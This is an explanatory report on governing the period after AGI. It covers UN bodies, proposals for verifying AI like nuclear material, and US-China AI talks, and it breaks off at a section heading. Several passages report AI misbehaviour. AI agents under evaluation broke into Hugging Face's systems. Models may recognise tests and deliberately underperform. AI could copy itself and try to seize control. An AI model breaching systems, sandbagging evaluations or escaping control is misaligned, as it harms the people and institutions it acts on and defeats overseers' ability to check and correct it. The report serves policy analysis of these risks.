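# Is there a coordinated plan for the time after artificial general intelligence is built?

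## What a plan for the time after AGI would have to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and some forecasters expect it within a year or two. If they succeed, somebody will have to decide what the new systems are for, whether to build still more capable ones, and who gets the money they earn. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on who might end up in charge, describes four possible outcomes. Little might change at first, AI systems with aims of their own might take over, or the first project to build AGI might effectively become the world's government. The fourth possibility is that the world works out a joint response, which is the only one of these outcomes that takes preparation.

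### From AGI to superintelligence

No body has the authority to say what counts as AGI, and definitions differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets the threshold at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, which is much lower than "nearly all intellectual work". Such a system would still outperform people at many things from the start, since today's models already do.

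Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the term only when no human needs to intervene, and calls the partial version "AI R&D automation".

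An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in capability that this loop might cause. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, the pattern behind many explosion scenarios, the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The total never passes twenty-four months, so mathematically capability becomes infinite within two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that training runs and experiments would still take time, chips, energy and money, and that repeated self-training often levels off, so the curve would bend into an S, though nobody knows where.

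No study has established that AI systems can reliably accelerate their own improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that existing systems can retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making the next change. This evidence may be incomplete, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement disclose little. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much of their research the leading companies have automated.

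### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems have produced mathematical proofs that would have seemed far-fetched two years ago. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

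AI research itself is changing in the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) report that AI writes most of their new code. AI's judgement is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April. The AI Security Institute says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that designs its own successors, though an undisclosed one could exist.

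### An arrival without a date

A plan for the time after AGI seems to need a moment at which AGI arrives. There may not be one. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could be in no doubt once it had exploded. The two authors find fault with each way of defining an equivalent moment for AI:

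- A definition by effects, such as OpenAI's from 2018 (systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work"), describes the state of the economy as much as the machine. Nobody can test for it in a laboratory.
- A definition by inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands the world, runs into the difficulty of observing them.
- A definition by test scores encourages developers to build systems that beat the test.

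OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then OpenAI had changed its definition of AGI to systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. When he said the same thing earlier in the year, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

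*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither man's September statement named a definition, a test or a threshold. A test might not have settled much, because scores can depend on how the system is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Researchers also disagree about the date of AGI, which some put years earlier and others years later. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) quotes a Google vice-president who thinks AGI came with the first large language models and a veteran of the field who thinks today's systems learn too inefficiently to qualify.

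Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should change nothing for policymakers, which is more than their argument supports. If the threshold is blurred, a plan can use a different trigger, and their AI Snake Oil essay calls for early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they think could come long before AGI or long after it. But this trigger is also hard to see. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), by the policy writer Dean Ball, predicts that AI research will not be automated in one recognisable event, and that the automation will happen almost entirely out of public view.

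### Building AGI and living with it

A plan for building AGI safely covers how its makers test it, protect it from theft, and get it to pursue what they intend, which the field calls alignment. A plan for the time after AGI would have to settle questions that affect the rest of society, such as whom the AGI should obey. A company could build a perfectly obedient AGI without having answered that question.

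The two kinds of plan still overlap. A rule on whether AGI may design its successor, for example, belongs in both. It matters for safety because, as the AI Security Institute notes, each generation of AI has more influence on the next as AI systems take over more of the research. A flaw that the developers missed could pass from model to model, with fewer people in a position to notice it each time. The rule also settles whether the world gets superintelligence, how soon, and how far ahead of everyone else its owner will be. A safety engineer and a foreign minister would care about the rule for different reasons, and either could write it without consulting the other.

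### What "coordinated" means

Here, a plan counts as coordinated when several actors have accepted the same course of action, know that the others have accepted it, and can check that they are keeping to it. Two companies might each be willing to stop training if the other stops, but if neither knows that the other is willing, both will carry on. Even if they exchange promises, each still needs a way to find out what is running in the other's data centres. Checking this is called verification.

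The problem is worse between countries, where a policy that looks sensible to one government can fail because of how another responds. Jim Mitre, a vice-president at RAND who used to work at the Pentagon, gave two examples in a 2025 interview with RAND. A crash programme to reach AGI first would make sense for a US government that wants to keep its lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but another country might use the time to get ahead.

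### Five questions

Any plan for the aftermath, whether it takes the form of a UN resolution, a company charter or a draft treaty, has to answer these:

1. What event starts the plan, and who declares that it has happened?
2. Who decides from then on? The answer could even be the AI systems themselves. Giving them the final say over decisions that governments or other human institutions now make is called a handover.
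3. Does development go on to superintelligence, and how fast?
4. Who receives the income, and who gets access to the systems?
5. Whom does the plan bind, and how does anyone check that they comply?

### A Monday at an AI company

Suppose a company discovers one Monday that its model can replace its research staff. For a month, copies of the model have chosen the questions, run the experiments and judged the results, and the work is as good as the staff's. (In reality the company would probably discover this gradually, for the reasons Ball gives.) The company is based in a country whose government has a rival.

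Whether a plan takes effect depends on how its trigger is worded. A model that can do AI research may be no good at running a hospital or arguing a case in court, so it might not trigger a plan that begins "when AGI exists", but it would trigger one that begins when AI can do AI research. The company that built the model needs a rule, written in advance, on which result counts and whom it must tell, because its interests conflict. The AI Snake Oil essay points to the enormous incentives to declare AGI, but if a declaration brought restrictions, the company would have an equally good reason to keep quiet. Its government needs a right to be told the result and people who can repeat the test. A rival government will probably hear a rumour within days, and needs some way to tell a real result from marketing.

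By default, the chief executive and the board decide what happens next. This matters beyond the company because somebody has to choose the principles the AI will follow, and Forethought thinks the most obvious choice would give the project's own governing board the final say. The note predicts that a government would then intervene in a private project, hastily and without other countries. To avoid that, the company would have to know in advance who can order a stop, and the government would have to know which office gives the order, under what law, and who can overrule it. A rival country has no vote but can make threats, including war and an embargo on the components needed to make chips, so a plan would have to give it somebody to call and a reason to call first.

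On Tuesday the research managers ask whether to set the model to work on its successor. The company can refuse, agree to one new generation followed by a round of tests, or let the model run without such a limit. The second option is a form of pacing, which means limiting how fast capability grows without stopping development. If the government orders a hold, the order has to bind the company's domestic competitors too, or it will only change which company leads. The rival government has to decide whether its own laboratories will wait, and without evidence it can only guess whether the company's are waiting. They face the same dilemma Mitre described, but have only a few days to resolve it.

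Little money changes hands in the first week, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economic effects to take decades, because businesses and laws adapt slowly. Still, the company has to choose between selling the model and keeping it for its own research, and it owes an answer to its own employees, who are the first people whose jobs the model can do. Its government has to say how the public will share in the gains, whether through taxes, shareholdings or free access, or at least avoid giving up the option. The most urgent question is what share to promise the rival, and the promise has to be made that week even though the income is many years off. Forethought argues that countries outside the project need major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty, because the prospect of a foreign world government makes them more likely to steal the model, cut corners on safety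 or launch a military strike.

If everyone agreed to wait, the company would have to show what its computers are doing, its government would have to let a foreign power see some of that evidence, and the rival would have to open its own data centres in return. An inspector would want to know how much of the research AI performs, how much compute (chips and data-centre capacity) goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the latest improvements came from AI's own ideas. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of these three figures. Inspection also carries a risk, because AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code and models, and anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems.

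An agreement between a handful of companies and two governments would also have to take in many more parties as AI work gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

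## The United Nations: a scientific panel, an intergovernmental dialogue and a proposed AGI agency

The United Nations is an obvious place to look for a joint response to AGI, because almost every country belongs to it. It has two bodies devoted to AI: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet once a year to discuss it. Neither can make rules or inspect companies. In May 2025, three months before the General Assembly created the two bodies, a group of experts drew up a much more ambitious proposal that explicitly addressed AGI.

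### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, sets the Panel's membership at 40. Members serve three-year terms and represent themselves rather than their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Panel could not, for example, recommend a ban on advanced AI agents, even if it reported that nobody knows how to control them.

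The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary. The resolution lists seven topics for discussion, including safety, human rights and open-source software, but not AGI. In 2027 the co-chairs will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, the closest the process comes to negotiation.

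The Assembly gave neither body its own budget, so both depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. It also limited them to non-military AI, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks. Excluding military AI leaves a large gap, since a government that hears of a rival's AGI will probably worry about its military uses first. Neither body is permanent. The Assembly can decide whether to keep them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to them, in the session that opens in September 2027.

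### Their first year

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, and on 1 July they published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It covers a wide range of subjects, from crop forecasting to chatbots that encourage suicidal users. AGI and superintelligence appear in only one sentence, which is about how the meaning of "AI" has changed over the years.

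The Panel comes close to the subject in places. It lists self-improving agents and exponential acceleration among the possible long-term developments, and warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. This would be a good start to a plan, but the Panel gives no dates for "long-term" and does not discuss who should be in charge by then.

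The mandate and the need for 40 people to agree partly explain this. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies survive only if they balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. Members of the Panel are also wary of how people talk about the largest risks. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the Panel, says that investing in fear is not very helpful. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair and one of the founders of modern AI, wants to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Almost everything about the time after AGI is extrapolation, so a panel that stays close to the evidence will have little to contribute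 until late in AGI's development.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can move quickly when there is an event to study. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio described three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it. All three were present. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is a strong phrase at the UN because collective security is the Security Council's purpose.

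The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference at which fifty countries signed the UN Charter. The meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw views converging on several points, including AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE's list of recurring themes also includes human rights and the protection of children, but not AGI.

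For most of the delegations these were sensible priorities. The Panel's preliminary report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A country with no data centres has more immediate use for one than for a rule about superintelligence, although superintelligence would affect it too.

### Five proposals for AGI

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly is a group of people who used to preside over the Assembly. It can advise but has no formal power. In 2025 it convened a panel of experts under Jerome Glenn, who runs a network of futures researchers called the Millennium Project. Bengio was a member, as was the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), warned that AGI might arrive within the decade and that unmanaged competition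 would make its development more dangerous. They wanted the Assembly to consider five measures, which have fared as follows:

- A global AGI observatory would track progress and give governments early warning. The Scientific Panel does part of this job, but its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it notes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. If a company's model replaced its research staff one Monday, the Panel would probably find out when the public did.
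- An international certification system would establish whether an AGI is secure and trustworthy. No such system exists. The Panel found that developers still define their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests and no outside verification.
- A framework convention is a treaty that fixes aims and institutions first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. The one for AGI would have sorted systems into tiers of risk, drawn red lines and spread the benefits. Governments have not begun to negotiate it.
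- A UN agency for AGI was the boldest idea, and the experts asked only for a quick study of whether it was feasible. The UN has not commissioned one, though the idea has since found prominent supporters.
- A special session of the General Assembly would have taken up the other four. There is no sign of it. The Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue instead.

A framework convention may be too slow even if governments want it. The climate convention took effect in 1994, but its first protocol with binding targets, agreed at Kyoto, took effect only in 2005. Shortly before the end of his term, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop an independently monitored framework for AI risks by next year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cursa contra cronometru pentru controlul IA. Apelul de ultimă oră al ONU*. He suggested starting with common safety measures, a system of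 evaluation and minimum requirements for independent oversight.

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission backed an agency on 21 September by signing the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Guterres endorsed the idea the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The call has no legal force. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes.

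### Inspecting plutonium and inspecting AI

Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, would like the new institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI made a similar suggestion in 2023. The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to make weapons.

Most of the checking is done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. A country that renounces nuclear weapons under the treaty declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then take the stock at the start of a period, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a gap of that size is alarming. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, and swabs from walls and equipment can reveal undeclared work. If a country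 breaks the rules, the agency's board reports it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

An AI agency could do similar bookkeeping with chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips can provide 216 million chip-hours in ninety days. The operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would check whether any were missing. A 5% gap would be equivalent to 5,000 chips running non-stop for the whole period on something undeclared. Inspectors would also have a good idea of how many chips exist, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to the Panel, single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several stages: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for making leading chips and Nvidia for designing them.

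The difficulty is finding out what the chips were doing. The same hardware can answer customers' questions or run a month of automated AI research, and the two may look much alike from outside the building. To be sure, an inspector would need to see code or detailed records, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Inspecting plutonium does not transfer it to the inspector, but inspecting code or records reveals the secrets they contain. A trained model is also harder to account for than plutonium. It is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

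AI also has no equivalent of the eight kilograms. An agency could set a limit on computing power, but the limit would quickly go out of date if AI work keeps getting cheaper at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. A limit on what a model can do would be closer to what people are worried about, but it would depend on tests, and the Panel warns that models may recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. Glenn's experts acknowledged that their comparison was loose, because uranium does not rewrite itself and is not smarter than the people who guard it.

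The politics are even harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and these countries accept inspections only as far as they choose. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to begin with the countries leading in AI. According to the Panel's figures for 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and another 15% was in China.

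### The American refusal

Over a series of international AI summits, the United States has become less willing to join even loose arrangements. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following year, leading companies promised to set risk limits and not to develop or release models that exceeded them. In Paris in February 2025, the American delegation refused to sign the closing statement. A year later, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, though the United States did endorse the summit's voluntary closing declaration.

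Also in February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel, two of whom are American. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. Since the US government objects even to a panel with no powers, it is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Stubb thinks self-interest will change minds. He predicted in a Politico interview, reported in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, that both the United States and China would benefit from guardrails. The Panel argues that shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. On this view, Washington could reject "global governance" and still accept a way of checking on China. Stubb would also accept an agency outside the UN if the UN's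 name were the obstacle. His co-sponsor, the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and G20, the clubs of large economies, will take up the idea because they are more focused. So far the G7 has concentrated on more immediate problems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on child safety at the group's 2026 summit in France, and discussions of supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

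Supporters can also point out that nuclear inspection began without France and China, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union backed the treaty from the start, while the countries behind the September call all belong to the group that shares the remaining 10% of computing power. Their best source of leverage is probably the Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the call and whose company ASML makes machines that every leading chipmaker needs. The Dutch could in principle make inspection a condition of sale, but the call contains no such threat.

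An agency without the United States could not supervise the companies most likely to build AGI. It could still write standards and train inspectors, which would save time if the US government decided to join after a serious accident. China is more open to international bodies and has proposed a world AI organisation of its own, but it would gain little from an agency that inspected China and not the United States.

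### The UN's answers to the five questions

1. Nothing starts a UN plan at present. The "capability thresholds" in the September call are a promising trigger, since they would work without anyone declaring AGI, but somebody would have to define them and decide who announces that a model has crossed one.
2. Companies and their governments would go on deciding. Under the call, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. An agency on the IAEA model could go further and refer a violator to the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. None of the five signed the call.
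3. The UN has no position on whether AI should go on to superintelligence. Glenn's experts would have let a convention draw red lines, whereas the September call, DCNews notes, does not ask for research to slow down.
4. Sharing is the question that UN bodies have discussed most, though mainly for today's AI. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help pay for computing power and skills in poorer countries. The Panel calls distribution "the unresolved core question" and cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. A fund for data centres would not go far towards replacing those wages.
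5. The Panel and the Dialogue bind nobody, and the call binds nobody either. Verification is one of the functions that the proposed institution would have, but no government has offered to be inspected first.

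## China's strategy and its 2026 agreement with the United States to talk

China has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, so a worldwide plan for AGI would need its consent. The Chinese government supports international rules for AI, but its published plans are mostly about spreading the technology, and none covers the time after AGI. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

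### China's proposals to the world

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points encourage countries to build and use AI, with more data centres, open-source software and training for people in poorer countries. The safety point calls for governments to assess risks, sort AI systems into tiers, and find ways to share warnings and respond to emergencies. The plan also supports the UN's Panel and Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later, but it does not discuss AGI.

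On the same day Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. The organisation would help countries work together on research, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate their rules. Stubb wants an inspection agency, but China has not suggested letting the organisation check what anyone's data centres are doing. When a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, summarised China's approach on 28 September 2026, he called the UN the main channel for AI governance and offered to keep talking to the United States. He did not mention the new organisation, according to *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (吴 and 冯, 2026).

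### AGI in China's national plans

China's domestic plans are also mainly about using AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention both to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guarding against risks. The term can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot.

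A government-backed safety framework from 2024 acknowledges that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. It gives guidance on preventing this, but does not cover who would control an AGI that behaved well or who would get the money it made.

Some Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive regards AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The government may have made unpublished plans for what to do if these companies succeed, but other countries could not coordinate with a plan they did not know about.

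### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as a "setting up the table" meeting that produced no major agreements. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without such talks.

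President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a pro-Trump policy institute, lists biological, nuclear and cyber risks among those the guardrails would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists. This is a much easier subject than AGI because neither government benefits when terrorists get a powerful model. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

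On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. They met mainly to discuss trade, but their teams also held talks on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted them to agree on what the main risks were. His examples were non-state actors and AI agents that escape control, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

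### Two versions of the same agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. Each government published its own summary when the visit ended, with only a few sentences on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical. The two countries will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The American version uses the name "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI, while the Chinese version keeps the old name. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

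Neither version limits what anyone may build or provides for inspections. The dialogue's only stated purpose is to exchange views, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, does not want it to do much more. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Kratsios warned the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The biggest gap is that nobody has defined an incident. It is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

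Bessent's examples give some idea of what the Americans have in mind. An "incident" would presumably include an attack on a Chinese bank by an American company's AI agents that had escaped its control, or a criminal gang's theft of a model that can design biological weapons. On a natural reading, it would not include a company's discovery that its model can replace its research staff, because nothing would have gone wrong. The company's government would therefore have no reason to use the channel, even though this is the news a rival would most want to hear.

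The government would also have good reasons to keep quiet. A report that a model had escaped would reveal that the model existed and that its makers could not control it. A report of automated research would reveal how far ahead the company was, which might provoke the rival. The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments first.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing it would be useful even without an agreement on AGI, because governments that test models in the same way could more easily believe each other's results.

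The incident channel was still not working by the middle of the month. The two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters interviews with people briefed on the preparations, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, under which "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions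 human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The Czech article also raises the question of what would count as involvement, since a commander might approve each strike, or might approve a whole campaign in the morning and leave the rest to the machine. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

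The dialogue promised in September was due to take place on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December there was no public report of a meeting or any result. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, so the governments had kept talking in some form.

The two countries had also kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These restrictions slow China down, as intended, but could make a later agreement harder. If the United States proposed that both countries pause, China might see this as another way to preserve the American lead.

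### Human control, or leaving things as they are

At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Before the summit, Trump had written that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. Headlines presented Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting them.

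Trump claimed that China's position was the same as his, and he was partly right. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for limits on the pace of AI development that September, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, ChinaTechNews reports. Each government thus suspected that slowing down would benefit the other. Xi's phrase about human control does not commit him to slowing down. A country can say that AI must stay under human control while building more capable systems as fast as it can, until it builds one that nobody knows how to control. Xi has not publicly said what China would do then. He has also not said which humans should have control, which matters a great deal because it could be an elected government, a company's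 board or the Communist Party.

Xi has repeatedly asked for cooperation on safety, and his government wants the UN to play the central role, which Trump's government rejects. By November, Trump had moved a little toward cooperation. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, neither he nor Xi has much reason to stop just short of superintelligence.

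### What a crisis hotline can do

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline was a direct teletype link, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries chose text over voice because it gave each side time to translate a message and think about the reply.

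The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war.

A channel for AI could do the same job. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might well suspect the American government. American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly that the attack was an accident and explain how to recognise and block the agents. Rivals can cooperate in this way, and Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily, observes that Washington and Moscow worked together on nuclear risks while competing fiercely. It helps if the officials have spoken before,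 and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

A hotline cannot make the other side answer or tell the truth. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. President Carter used the Moscow hotline in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and said publicly that part of the reply was false.

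Lying would be a bigger problem with AI. In 1967 the Soviet navy was close enough to see what the American forces did next. If the White House told Beijing that an American company had stopped training its next model, China could not check the claim in the same way, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. The channel would need some form of verification to reassure anyone about a pause.

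The Americans and Soviets also took eight years after setting up their 1963 link to write down what they had to report. In a 1971 agreement they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The September agreement is closer to the 1963 link than to the 1971 list. A list for AI could begin with agents loose on the other country's computers and the theft of dangerous models. To be of much use for AGI, it would also have to include the automation of AI research. The governments would find that far harder to accept, because they would be reporting successes as well as accidents. They would probably need to agree on the list in much less than eight years.

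### The answers of China and the September agreement to the five questions

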